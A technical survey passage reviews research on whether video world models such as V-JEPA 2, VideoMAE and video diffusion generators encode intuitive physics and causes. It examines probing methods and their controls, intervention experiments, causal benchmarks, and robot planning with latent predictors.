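Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) made 392 simulated clips for *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, each showing a ball rolling at a whole-number speed from 1 to 7 metres per second. Guessing the average speed, 4, for every clip gives a mean squared error of 4. A probe that is typically wrong by 0.4 has a mean squared error of 0.16, so its R² is 1 − 0.16/4 = 0.96. For the direction of motion, the probe outputs the cosine and sine of the angle, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction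 but far apart as numbers. Outputs of 0.69 and 0.72 correspond to an angle of about 46°.

The smallest V-JEPA 2 model tested has 1,024 numbers per layer, so a linear probe has more weights than there are clips. Such a probe can fit any labels on its training clips, even random ones, so only its score on new clips is evidence of what the network represents.

### Where motion appears in the layers

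Joseph and colleagues probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2. They tested plausibility by training probes to separate possible from impossible videos in IntPhys. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near 50% for about the first third of the layers, rose sharply to between 85% and 95%, peaked in the middle layers, and then fell towards the output. Probes could first read a ball's direction at the same depth as plausibility, but they could read its speed from the earliest layers.

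Speed may be easier to decode than direction because a faster ball changes more of the picture between frames, so a probe could estimate its speed without any record of where the ball went. Direction requires comparing positions over time. Before the transition, a direction probe trained on one half of the picture worked poorly on the other half, and afterwards it worked much better. This suggests that the network turns scattered local signals into a code for direction that is the same everywhere in the picture.

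Probes could read acceleration as early as velocity, so Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't derive one from the other. Their clips can't really show this, because the ball starts from rest in every accelerating clip. Its average speed is therefore proportional to its acceleration, and a probe could get the acceleration from the speed alone.

They also found that plausibility and direction occupy almost separate parts of the latent representation, which overlap no more than random parts would. They take this as evidence against a compact physical state that the network reuses for every task, like the one in a physics engine. But two of the three violations in IntPhys are objects vanishing and objects changing shape, and a network doesn't need the direction of motion to detect either. A test in which plausibility depended on direction would be more informative.

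### Which kind of training makes plausibility readable?

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?*, compared latent predictors, models that reconstruct hidden pixels, and a diffusion model, LTX-Video. This is the first version of the paper that later became *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*

The two benchmarks used were IntPhys 2 and Minimal Video Pairs (MVP). In IntPhys 2, a set of four videos counts as correct only if both possible videos get higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones, which guessing achieves one time in six. MVP consists of pairs of similar-looking videos with opposite answers, and the probe must get both right, which guessing achieves one time in four.

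The table compares a linear probe with an attentive probe, which receives each block's representation separately and can compare different moments of the clip. Scores are percentages for the best layer.

| | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 51.0 | 56.9 | 48.7 | 94.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 41.2 | 58.8 | 47.3 | 93.3 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 35.3 | 66.7 | 43.9 | 93.7 |
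| VideoMAE | 35.3 | 58.8 | 37.5 | 92.0 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 47.1 | 15.7 | 38.6 | 91.1 |
| LTX-Video | 49.0 | 47.1 | 50.0 | 84.3 |
| Guessing | 16.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Punzo and colleagues conclude, mainly from results with the attentive probe, that latent prediction makes physics most accessible. The order changes with the linear probe. LTX-Video comes first on MVP, and V-JEPA 2.1, the best model on IntPhys 2 with the attentive probe, ties for last. The IntPhys 2 scores, which come from only 51 sets of videos, are also unstable. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE score 17 to 20 points higher in the later version of the paper, and most of the gaps between models are much smaller than that.

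The attentive probe's high scores on MVP are also hard to interpret. The probe has its own attention layers and was trained on about 5,900 labelled clips, so it may have learned to compute part of the answer from simpler information, which a linear probe is much less able to do.

Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames of the test clips to check whether the probes relied on the order of events. On MVP, the scores of a small nonlinear probe fell by 39 to 61%. On IntPhys 2, the score of V-JEPA's attentive probe didn't change, so that probe wasn't relying on the order of events.

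*The Invisible Hand of Physics* reaches the opposite ranking. Its linear probes classified single videos from IntPhys and InfLevel, and averaged 81.3% for Wan 2.1 and 71.4% for V-JEPA 2. These figures average over all layers, which lowers V-JEPA 2's score if the first third of its layers are near chance, as Joseph and colleagues found. Wan's best layer reached 88.9%, about as good as V-JEPA 2's best layers in Joseph and colleagues' tests.

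A diffusion model's score also depends on how researchers obtain its representations. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* ran the generation process backwards, from a finished clip to noise, and probed the network along the way. Accuracy was 82% with 100 small steps but 57% with 20 larger ones, even though the 20-step process could still recover the clip with little loss. So neither paper settles which kind of training encodes more physics.

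### Plausibility without video training

Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, read plausibility from networks that had never trained on video. An image encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers z(t), so a video becomes a path through latent space. Each step of the path is

v(t) = z(t+1) − z(t)

and the angle θ between one step and the next shows how sharply the path bends:

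cos θ(t) = v(t) · v(t+1) ÷ (‖v(t)‖ ‖v(t+1)‖)

If a path in two dimensions goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 0), the angle between its two steps is 0°. If the second step goes to (1, 1) instead, the angle is 90°. GEOPHYS uses the average angle, how much the angle and step length vary, the size of changes from one step to the next, and the error of a simple linear forecast of the next point. The hypothesis is that ordinary motion gives a smooth path and impossible events disrupt it.

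Internò and colleagues tested four image encoders, using one of the five measures for each. On the simulated pairs in LikePhys, the encoders identified the impossible video 78 to 81% of the time, compared with 62% for a linear probe trained on features from one of them. On IntPhys 2, the encoders scored 59 to 62%, slightly above the 57.5% that V-JEPA 2 achieved using the surprise score.

These results show how much a plausibility test can reward sensitivity to smoothness. On LikePhys's faucet scene, one encoder scored 97% and another 19%, so by the second encoder's measure the impossible water was smoother in most pairs. Playing a video backwards also leaves the measures unchanged. Each encoder processes one frame at a time, so it can't keep track of an object behind a screen. When Internò and colleagues compared one measure with recordings of human brain activity, the human signal stayed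 high while the objects were hidden, but the encoder's fell towards zero. They don't claim that the encoders represent physics.

The paper's headline score on IntPhys 2 is 93.3%, close to the human 96.4%. It was obtained by using the answer from whichever of four encoders was most confident about each pair. If the encoders made independent errors, at least one would be right in about 98% of pairs, so the rule would have to pick a correct encoder almost every time one existed. That would be surprising for encoders that are individually right only 60% of the time. The individual scores are safer evidence until someone replicates the combined result.

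GEOPHYS is still useful in practice. Using it to choose the best of 16 clips from the video generator MAGI-1 raised the Physics-IQ score from 50.0 to 64.5, compared with 62.3 using V-JEPA 2. Part of the gain may come from choosing stiller clips, since the selections that scored higher on Physics-IQ contained less movement.

### Did the network compute it?

A successful probe shows that the representation contains the information. But that information could already have been in the input, or the probe could have computed it. Researchers use several controls to distinguish these cases.

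One check on a probe is a control task, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks for language models in 2019. They gave each word a random label and kept that label the same in the test. A probe that does well on such a task is strong enough to memorise, so its success on the real task is less evidence about what the network represents. Shuffling the labels of whole videos is a weaker check, because no probe can predict random labels for videos it has never seen. It mainly catches leaks between the training and test data.

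In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) shuffled labels in this way, and R² fell to about zero. They also trained the same kind of probe on the network's input, which is a more demanding control. They rendered 200 simulated videos each of rolling, colliding and flying balls, added noise, and ran them through three diffusion models: Wan 2.1, CogVideoX 1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0.

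When the noise was 10,000 times as strong as the video, probes on the input did no better than chance, but probes inside the network could already recover the rolling ball's motion. Probes for the strength of gravity, which varied between videos, reached an R² of only 0.07 to 0.12 on a single moment of the clean compressed video, but 0.41 to 0.81 on the network's representation of the same moment. Gravity only becomes visible over several frames, so the network must have combined information from different times.

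The information was concentrated around the ball. Averaging only the 1 to 2% of positions nearest to it gave better results than averaging the whole picture. The models therefore seem to store something like a separate record for each object, although nobody trained them to.

Kneifl and colleagues also tested the probes on new scenes, which had a soda can instead of the ball, a different floor, a side view or more balls. They kept each probe's weights and used ten new videos to adjust only its scale and offset. The median R² fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for Wan and from 0.98 to 0.91 for CogVideoX, but from 0.84 to 0.30 for Open-Sora. A probe can therefore score well on familiar scenes even if its readings depend heavily on how the scene looks.

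Untrained networks are as useful a control for probes as for surprise scores. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, trained small latent predictors on recordings from a real robot, with camera images, the gripper's position and the force at its wrist as input. A linear probe could read the current force from the trained network with an R² of 0.88, and from an untrained copy with an R² of 0.91. Random layers preserve much of their input, so the trained network's score is not evidence of learning. For the force 0.4 seconds later, R² was 0.47 with the trained network and 0.38 with the untrained one, so training did improve that prediction.

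### What training makes a network keep

When Tan and colleagues gave a network the same inputs but trained it to predict only image representations, R² for the current force fell to −0.16. This training made the force unreadable from the network's internal representations, although the force was still one of its inputs.

A closer study used PokeWorld, a simulator in which a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. Stiffness mainly affects how hard an object pushes back. The R² for stiffness was about zero in a network that received touch as an input but didn't have to predict it, and 0.43 in one that had to predict touch without receiving it.

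The same reasoning applies to velocity. A ball's speed has little effect on the next frame but a large effect on where the ball is 16 frames later. In one setting, adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead to the usual next-step prediction raised R² for velocity from 0.30 to 0.64. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) argues that if a latent predictor's target comes from a single frame, the target can't contain velocity at all, whatever the encoder. This limit doesn't apply to V-JEPA, because its target encoder processes the whole clip.

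### Encoded is not the same as used

A network may compute a quantity without using it to make predictions. Researchers test this by changing the representation of the quantity and checking whether the prediction changes accordingly. Many experiments make the change but don't check the prediction.

Joseph and colleagues altered V-JEPA 2's representation so that balls rolling in eight directions would all register as moving at 90°. Changing only the part that a single probe used had little effect. They then trained a series of probes, each on what the earlier ones had left unused, and changed the parts used by 20 of them at once. A separate probe, trained on other clips, then gave directions that averaged 12° from the target, down from 83°. The network evidently stores direction in many overlapping ways. But this result again comes from a probe, so it doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 would have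 predicted a different path.

In another intervention in the same paper, Joseph and colleagues targeted attention, the mechanism by which one block of video draws information from others. They cut the attention between blocks close together in time, only in the layers around the transition. Accuracy on plausibility fell from 78% to 52%, while accuracy at recognising still images fell only from 34% to 30%. The plausibility signal therefore depends on these layers comparing nearby moments.

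Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, claims more than the experiment supports. Alam added the weights of a plausibility probe at layer 5 of VideoMAE to the network's representation and found that the probe's output changed, but adding a probe's own weights to its input is bound to change its output. Adding the weights after layer 5 had no effect, which Alam takes as evidence that physics is localised in the earlier layers. But the probe read layer 5, so changes made after that layer could not affect it.

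Kneifl and colleagues checked whether changing the representation also changed the generated video. They selected random seeds for which the ball rolled left, then pushed the representation towards "right" during the early part of generation. In all three models, this made the ball roll right more often than asking for it in the prompt did. Prompting worked for 30% of the seeds with Wan and for less than 5% with the other two models. Pushing towards "left" never made the ball roll right.

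This is the clearest evidence that a generative video model uses information a probe can find, but it is less clear what that information represents. The change was different for each position and moment in the clip, so it might have directly specified where the ball should appear later, rather than altering anything like a velocity. Applying the same change throughout the clip didn't work, and neither did attempts to steer other quantities.

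Tan and colleagues compared reading and use without altering the representation. For each hidden property, they measured

S = change in the network's forecast per unit of the property ÷ true change per unit

S is 1 if the forecast depends on the property as it should, and 0 if the forecast doesn't depend on it. Drag was hard to read from one network, especially while the finger was touching the object. Yet the network's forecasts of glide distance decreased with drag almost exactly as they should (S = 1.04). Another network had received extra training to make the hidden properties readable. A probe could read drag from it almost perfectly during a glide, but the network predicted that objects with *more* drag would glide farther. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks a quantity, and even when a probe succeeds, that is poor evidence that the network uses the quantity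 correctly.

### How physics can stay hidden

The second network shows how a model can encode physics that doesn't appear in its output, since the part that makes the prediction may not use that information. Tan and colleagues tested this by freezing the network and training new output stages on top of it to predict how a push would move an object. An output stage trained the usual way, to match future latent representations, had an error of 0.34, where 1 is the error from predicting that the push has no effect. Training on the effect of the push itself reduced the error to 0.19. Both output stages used the same frozen representation, so it had contained information that the usual training left unused.

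Information can also fade before it reaches the output, as information about plausibility did in the later layers of V-JEPA 2. A network can also encode the state of a scene at each moment without having the right rule for predicting the next one. Kneifl and colleagues trained probes that could read a ball's speed before and after a collision, but the collision had already happened in the video, so the probes' success doesn't show that the generator would have worked out the second speed from the first.

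The same caution applies to the claim in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* that diffusion models encode physics even when their own videos break it. The paper takes its examples of bad output from other studies and probes the networks mainly on benchmark videos. When a model generates a video from scratch, it has no correct video to encode and may never form the representation that the probe found. A direct test would probe a model while it generates a clip that breaks a physical law, and check whether its activations encode the correct speed or position.

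## Do the models represent causes?

Steering a network's internal activations can show which information its predictions depend on, but not whether the network correctly predicts what happens when someone changes something in the world, which is the third of the four claims about world models.

### Three kinds of question

Suppose we have 100 video clips of a room with a lamp and a fan. In 40 of them, someone off camera has switched both on, and in the other 60 both are off. We can ask three kinds of question about this room.

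The first is what usually follows. If the lamp is lit, is the fan on? It is in all 40 clips with a lit lamp, so

P(fan on | lamp lit) = 40/40 = 100%

The second is what would follow if somebody changed something. Suppose a visitor lights the lamp with its own switch and leaves the fan alone. The fan will then be on only as often as the unseen hand has switched it on:

P(fan on | do(lamp lit)) = 40/100 = 40%

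But the same 100 clips could come from a room in which the hand lights only the lamp and a light sensor starts the fan. In that room the second answer is 100%. A network that learns only from clips like these can't distinguish the two rooms, however many it receives. Statisticians call a hidden common cause, like the hand in the first room, a confounder.

The third kind of question is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, if the lamp and fan are both on in a clip, would the fan have run if the bulb had been dead? In the room with two switches it would have, because we know from the clip that the hand came. The second kind of question doesn't take into account what happened in a particular clip. If the bulb were removed in advance, the fan would run in 40% of all clips from that room, but it would still run in all the clips where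 it ran with the bulb in place.

| | Two switches | Light sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is lit. Is the fan on? | 100% | 100% |
| A visitor lights the lamp. Is the fan on? | 40% | 100% |
| Both were on. Would the fan have run with a dead bulb? | yes | no |

The usual reply is that real footage is much more varied. In video from thousands of homes, some bulbs will be dead, and a fan that runs beside a dark lamp rules out the sensor. These accidents work as experiments, provided that whatever broke the bulb didn't also affect the fan. A power cut wouldn't help, since it stops both. The hand is also often visible, so a network can take it into account. Pretraining on enough video might therefore let a network answer many questions of the second kind. However, if dead bulbs are rare in the footage, always linking the fan to the lamp adds little to the network's prediction error.

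### Launching events

When one square slides up to another and the second moves off at once, adults see the first as making the second move. Psychologists call this a launching event. In 1987, Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble tested whether six-month-olds also see it that way. They habituated one group of infants to a film of a launch and another to a film with a short pause between the contact and the second square's movement. Then each group saw its own film in reverse.

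Reversing either film changes the direction of movement. Reversing the launch also swaps the roles, so the square that was pushed now does the pushing. Infants who had seen the launch recovered more interest than the other group. If infants saw only movement, both groups should have recovered about the same amount. Kominsky, Li and Carey (2022), in *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, cite this study as evidence that infants understand by six months that one object can set another moving by hitting it.

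*YoCausal* borrows the logic of reversal to test 13 video generators, with real clips instead of moving squares. A vision-language model sorted 1,232 clips into those that show a cause and its effect, such as a hammer shattering a vase, and those that don't, such as a car cruising along a road. For each group, the researchers counted how often a generator's denoising loss was higher when the clip ran backwards, then subtracted:

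causal score = share of causal clips − share of other clips

People asked to pick the reversed version of a clip were right for 85.1% of the causal clips and 76.4% of the others. The difference, 8.7 points, is their causal score. The larger Wan 2.1 had the highest causal score of the generators, at 5.9 points (54.8% for causal clips and 48.9% for the others). The smaller LTX-Video was the best generator at telling forwards from backwards overall, at 58.9%, but its causal score was −0.2.

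These differences are small for a test of this size. If about half the clips in each collection are causal, the score has a standard error of about three points, so even the best of the 13 is less than two standard errors from zero. The loss also depends heavily on the kind of footage. HunyuanVideo's loss was higher when the clip was reversed for 86.5% of clips of human actions but only 25.8% of general everyday clips. The causal and non-causal clips show entirely different scenes, unlike the infants' two films, which were nearly identical apart from the pause, so a similar dependence on footage could easily produce a gap of a few points.

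The scores are somewhat informative, since a ranking that combined both measures agreed fairly well with people's ranking of how plausible the causes were in the generators' own videos (a rank correlation of 0.67). But a network can get every reversed clip right by learning that vases break and don't reassemble, which is enough to answer only the first kind of question.

### Working out what happened behind the wall

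To answer a question of the third kind, one first has to work out what did happen, including anything out of sight. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *X-VoE*, built an early test of this step. In one of their simulated scenes, a ball rolls behind a wall and either comes out on the far side or bounces back. There are 1,000 pairs of videos for each of three settings:

- *Predictive.* The network can tell beforehand whether a cube behind the wall will block the ball, so only one outcome is possible.
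- *Hypothetical.* The wall hides everything from start to finish. Both outcomes are possible, because there may or may not be a cube.
- *Explicative.* The wall rises at the end. If the ball bounced back and there is nothing behind the wall, the video is impossible.

Dai and colleagues compared PLATO, a general video predictor called PhyDNet, and their own model, XPL, which extends PLATO with a component that fills in hidden objects using both earlier and later frames. All three did well in the predictive setting, but only XPL was consistently above 50% in the explicative setting. This suggests that a network can predict the next event well without being able to revise its account of an earlier one, at least if the network is small and trained on scenes of this type.

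Scores in the hypothetical setting are harder to interpret. Dai and colleagues treat 50% as ideal, since neither video should be more surprising. But a viewer who thinks hidden cubes are slightly uncommon would find every rebound slightly more surprising and always pick the same video. In a similar scene with colliding balls, XPL's score rose by nearly 90 points from the hypothetical to the explicative setting. A model that started at 50% could gain at most 50 points, so XPL must have consistently favoured one of the two possible outcomes while the wall was down. That preference may be a mistake or a sensible guess about what walls usually hide.

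### Questions about real video

*CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models with 793 questions about first-person videos of activities such as cooking, climbing and basketball. Each question has five possible answers and comes in two versions, with the wrong answers reworded and the order changed. A model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly, which guessing would achieve 4% of the time. Foss and colleagues had already removed about 39% of their original questions because a language model could answer both versions without the video.

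| Type of question | Number | People (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: what happened | 288 | 90.6 | 76.0 | 64.6 |
| Anticipation: what comes next | 208 | 83.5 | 45.2 | 37.0 |
| Planning: steps towards a goal | 141 | 84.0 | 68.8 | 53.9 |
| Counterfactual: what if something had gone differently | 89 | 76.6 | 49.5 | 47.2 |
| Hypothetical: what else could happen here | 67 | 75.9 | 52.2 | 34.3 |
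| All | 793 | 84.8 | 61.7 | 51.0 |

These scores date from June 2025, so they are a poor guide to the best models at the end of 2026. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* accepts newer models on the same questions and keeps the answers private.

Even in 2025, the gap between people and Gemini was probably smaller than the 23 points in the table. People's scores seem to count single answers, whereas models had to get both versions of a question right. Foss and colleagues classed a question as medium if between 70% and 87% of people answered it correctly, and people scored 77% on medium questions. If people had needed to get two separate answers right, their score would have been nearer 60%. Models scored 10 to 12 points lower under this stricter rule, so the real gap was perhaps half of what the table shows.

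The low scores on anticipation may also result from sparse frame sampling. Gemini received ten frames from each clip, and the clips last 25 seconds on average, so the frames were about two and a half seconds apart. At that spacing, it is hard to tell which way a climber is about to move.

Some of the questions also require less causal knowledge than their labels suggest. One counterfactual question is whether another ball would be available if the player's ball got away, which a model can answer by finding another ball in the picture. Two newer sets of questions try to check the reasoning as well as the answer. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning with a diagram of causes drawn by experts, and *CaST-Bench* (2026) requires evidence from particular places and moments in the video. But all of these tests are for models that answer in text, and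 those models may have learned about causes from the text they were trained on.

### Changing one thing in the scene

Researchers can test generative models directly on the second kind of question by changing one thing in the opening frame and comparing the new video with the old one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, did this with 50 simulated chain reactions, such as rows of dominoes that set off further collisions. They removed, moved or resized one object, or changed its mass, a change described only in the prompt. Nine openly available generators produced videos for 225 pairs of original and changed scenes.

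A simulator supplied the true outcome for each scene, so the researchers knew which movements the change should add or remove and which it should leave alone. They scored both by how much the generated movement overlapped with the true movement, where 1 is perfect. Scores for the movements that should change were low for all four kinds of change. Some pairs of videos were nearly identical even though the change should have made them differ. For the movements that should have stayed the same, the best scores were only about 0.25 to 0.30.

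Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that the generators respond weakly and unselectively to interventions. The scores are better evidence that the responses are weak than that they are unselective. Even in the unchanged scenes, the generated movement overlapped with the true movement by only 0.19 on average, and by 0.31 for the best model, Wan 2.2. A generator that gets the original chain reaction wrong can't preserve the right parts of it, so we would expect low preservation scores even if it responded selectively to the change.

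An audit of 90 videos supports the same conclusion. The first mistake was an inconsistent scene or a missing event in 84% of them, and a wrong causal path, order or outcome in only 16%. These categories aren't fully separate, because a domino that stays up after another one hits it counts as a missing event even though the failure is also causal. When the prompt spelled out the whole chain of events, Wan 2.2's score on questions about whether the right events appeared rose from 0.25 to 0.53. But its score for overlap, which also required the movement to happen at the right time, rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in carrying a complicated scene forward, rather than in representing causes specifically.

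Models do better on simpler scenes. In the lamp experiment, most of the adapted models followed changes in the shaking that were absent from the training videos. However, they had trained on that one system and received the shaking as an input.

### Editing the input and running the model again

A group at Stanford uses edits of this kind to extract knowledge from a network without any further training. Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*, trained a network on pairs of video frames. It received the whole first frame and 1% of the second, and had to fill in the rest. BabyZWM, the model trained on recordings from children's head cameras, is a successor that receives 10%. If Ψ is the trained network, the method computes

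difference = Ψ(edited input) − Ψ(original input)

To find which pixels belong to a cup, a program places one small patch of the cup 10 pixels to the right in the second frame. If the network fills in a whole cup 10 pixels to the right and leaves the table where it was, the difference between the two predictions outlines the cup. To follow a point from one frame to the next, the program adds a small mark to the first frame and looks for it in the predicted second frame.

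Aw and colleagues report that, with this method, BabyZWM separated objects about as accurately as some versions of Mask2Former, a network trained on a large set of labelled images, though not as well as the more heavily supervised SAM 2. *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling* (Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier version to get the best result at the time on Physion, a benchmark for predicting physical outcomes. The method depends on the uneven masking, because moving one patch would otherwise contradict many others that still show the object at rest.

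Aw and colleagues call the method approximate causal inference, and the approximation can fail. During training, a visible patch of the second frame is always evidence of what happened, never the result of outside interference. Suppose such a network were trained on the clips of the lamp and the fan. If the program inserted a patch showing the lamp lit, the network would fill in a spinning fan, because the two always go together in the clips. Its prediction would match the answer to the first kind of question, 100%, but the right answer for the room with two switches is 40%.

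Moving a patch of a cup avoids this problem because the parts of a cup move together, whatever moves them. But if most cups in the footage move because someone is holding them, the network may predict that a nearby hand moves too. Bear and colleagues' method lets a tester add patches that hold chosen parts of the scene still, such as the hand. The tester then has to know in advance what the edit shouldn't affect, which is part of the causal knowledge the network was supposed to provide.

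*Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion* (2025) edits a separate description of the scene, then uses a diffusion model to generate the resulting video. This makes it easier to remove one object cleanly, but it also makes success weaker evidence about the video model, because the description has already divided the scene into objects and their relationships.

### Does a learner have to act?

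A robot that could press the lamp's switch itself would soon know which room it was in. If it lights the lamp at unrelated times, the fan will be off 60% of the time in the room with two switches, and never in the room with the sensor. The chance of seeing at least one lit lamp beside a fan that is off, within five presses, is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

So five actions can settle a question that the original clips could not, however many the model saw. This is the main argument that understanding causes requires interaction. Su and colleagues add that children may learn physics partly by relating their own movements to the changes they see.

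The causes need to vary independently of one another in the data, and including actions doesn't guarantee that. If a robot's operator lit the lamp only when the fan was already running, the recordings would be as ambiguous as the clips. The learner doesn't have to act itself, because a video of somebody else pressing the switch at unrelated times contains the same information, as long as the finger is visible. But a learner that acts has access to its reason for pressing the switch, and it can choose the test that would best separate two explanations. A network that only watches depends on somebody having filmed that test.

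Those who think video can suffice cite how much networks learn without any record of actions. Aw and colleagues treat the patches they edit as easily made substitutes for actions, and argue that training on raw video teaches a network enough to predict their effects. Neither BabyZWM nor V-JEPA 2 received actions in training, yet both did very well on the test in which a hand moves objects. When BabyZWM predicts how an object will move, several of its attention heads follow the hand, so it seems to rely on the right cause.

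Infant studies also provide some support for this side. Kominsky and colleagues cite a finding that three-month-olds, who can hardly grasp anything yet, are surprised when an object changes after a person reaches towards it without touching it. They can't have learned this expectation by handling many objects, although it might be innate rather than learned by watching.

These machine studies can't show how much actions contribute to what a model learns, because none of them trained the same network on the same footage with and without actions. Su and colleagues trained no model with actions, and their test was too hard to distinguish the models they compared. BabyZWM did well on a much easier test, and ordinary video contains a great many examples of hands pushing things. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from both video and actions, and its planning results are good evidence that the combination is useful.

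The case for interaction is strongest for properties that ordinary footage doesn't show. Aw and colleagues' test can't show whether a network accounts for mass, because the hand moves the object whatever it weighs. In PokeWorld, networks encoded stiffness only if they had to predict touch. This result supports the value of touch more than the value of acting, but a robot has to push an object to feel its stiffness.

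## Can robots plan with these models?

A robot that plans with a video model tries out actions in the model before it moves. This tests the strongest of the four claims, that a model's predictions are good enough to plan with. Researchers chose the videos in the earlier tests, but in planning a search procedure chooses what the model has to predict, and it can choose cases unlike anything in the training data.

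### The planning loop

The goal is usually a picture, such as a photograph of a cup standing on a plate. Planning then goes as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current camera frame and the goal picture into latent representations, z and z_goal.
2. A program draws several hundred random action sequences.
3. The action-conditioned model rolls each sequence forward from z and predicts the latent representation at the end.
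4. The program measures how far each prediction is from z_goal and keeps the closest sequences.
5. It draws new sequences around the average of those it kept, and repeats steps 3 and 4 several times.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new picture and starts again.

In *V-JEPA 2*, the quantity that the search tries to make as small as possible is

cost(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal ‖₁

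Here a₁ to a_T are the actions, P is the model's prediction after all T of them, and s is the position, angle and opening of the gripper.

Engineers call steps 2 to 5 the cross-entropy method. Suppose the gripper has to move 8 cm to the right, and the program first samples moves centred on zero. The best few might average 6 cm, so the next round samples moves around 6 cm with less spread, and after a few more rounds nearly all the moves are close to 8 cm. Step 6 lets the program correct for errors, because each new picture shows where the arm actually went.

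### V-JEPA 2 on a real arm

V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video. To build the action-conditioned version, V-JEPA 2-AC, the Meta team froze this encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters. They trained it on just under 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm that people operated by remote control. Nobody labelled the tasks, and the recordings include failures as well as successes.

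The team then tested the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in the recordings, and compared it with Octo and Cosmos. Octo is a policy that imitates recorded demonstrations without predicting anything. It had learned from over a million robot episodes, compared with about 23,000 for V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos is a video generator, and the team adapted a 2025 version of it to the same robot and used it for planning in the same way. The table shows success rates in per cent.

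| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 | 0 | 60 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Move a held cup | 15 | 75 | – | 60 |
| Move a held box | 70 | 75 | – | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 | 0 | 50 |

Each laboratory ran only ten trials per task, so these numbers are rough. The difference between V-JEPA 2-AC's success rates at picking up and placing a cup (80%) and at only grasping one (65%) could be chance, since it is about one standard error. Its lead over Octo with the cup is much too large to be chance.

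Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, and V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds on the same graphics card. At 18 actions per attempt, picking up and placing a cup would take 72 minutes with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2-AC. Because generating video is so slow, the Cosmos planner tested only 80 candidates per round, while the V-JEPA 2-AC planner tested 800. Some of the gap in success may come from Cosmos's smaller search rather than worse predictions.

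In this comparison, both planners looked only one action ahead. For picking and placing, people supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. The program moved on to the next picture after a fixed number of steps. The results are good evidence that V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the immediate effects of moving an arm, but much weaker evidence that it can plan a sequence of steps, since people had already done the long-range planning.

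Even the immediate predictions were imprecise. In one check, the movement that scored best was in the right direction but only about half as long as the correct one. Replanning makes such an error fairly harmless, since the arm covers part of the remaining distance each time. The team also limited each action to about 13 cm, because larger ones were rare in the recordings. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

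Robots can pick up a cup in plain view by planning with a version of V-JEPA 2, yet V-JEPA 2 did little better than guessing on IntPhys 2, which tests, among other things, whether a model keeps track of hidden objects. The robot evidently doesn't need that ability for this task.

### Planning in small simulated worlds

*LeWorldModel*, from March 2026, describes a far smaller latent predictor, with 15 million parameters, that trains on a single graphics card in a few hours. Its encoder and predictor learn together from recordings of simulated tasks and the actions taken in them. It prevents collapse with an extra loss term instead of a slowly changing target encoder. This term pushes the latent representations towards a bell curve in every direction.

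LeWorldModel represents each frame with only 192 numbers, so planning takes less than a second, up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, which is built on a large pretrained image encoder. LeWorldModel did better than DINO-WM at pushing a T-shaped block into place, slightly worse at moving a cube with a robot arm, and worse at the simplest task, getting from one room to another.

In the surprise test, LeWorldModel detected jumping objects even in the two-room world, where it planned worse than both of its main competing models. Success on this test is weak evidence that a model can plan well, because a jump across the room produces a very large prediction error, while many small errors can make a plan fail.

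LeWorldModel plans poorly over long distances. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to the place shown in a picture, it reached only 18% of its goals. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 73% by adding two levels on top of LeWorldModel. Each level has its own latent space, and each added level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below. The planner first makes a coarse plan at the top level, ending at the goal picture. The first predicted state in this plan becomes the goal for the next level down, and so on to the bottom level, which outputs the leg movements. Planning took less computation than with LeWorldModel alone. The 73% is an average over three training runs, each tested on 50 tasks.

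The higher levels kept the robot's position but lost much of the detail about its legs, which swing too quickly to predict far ahead. This changed the distances that the planner relies on. At the bottom level, the distance to the goal was about the same everywhere in the maze except near the goal, so it couldn't guide the search. At the higher levels, the distance shrank steadily as the robot moved along the corridors toward the goal.

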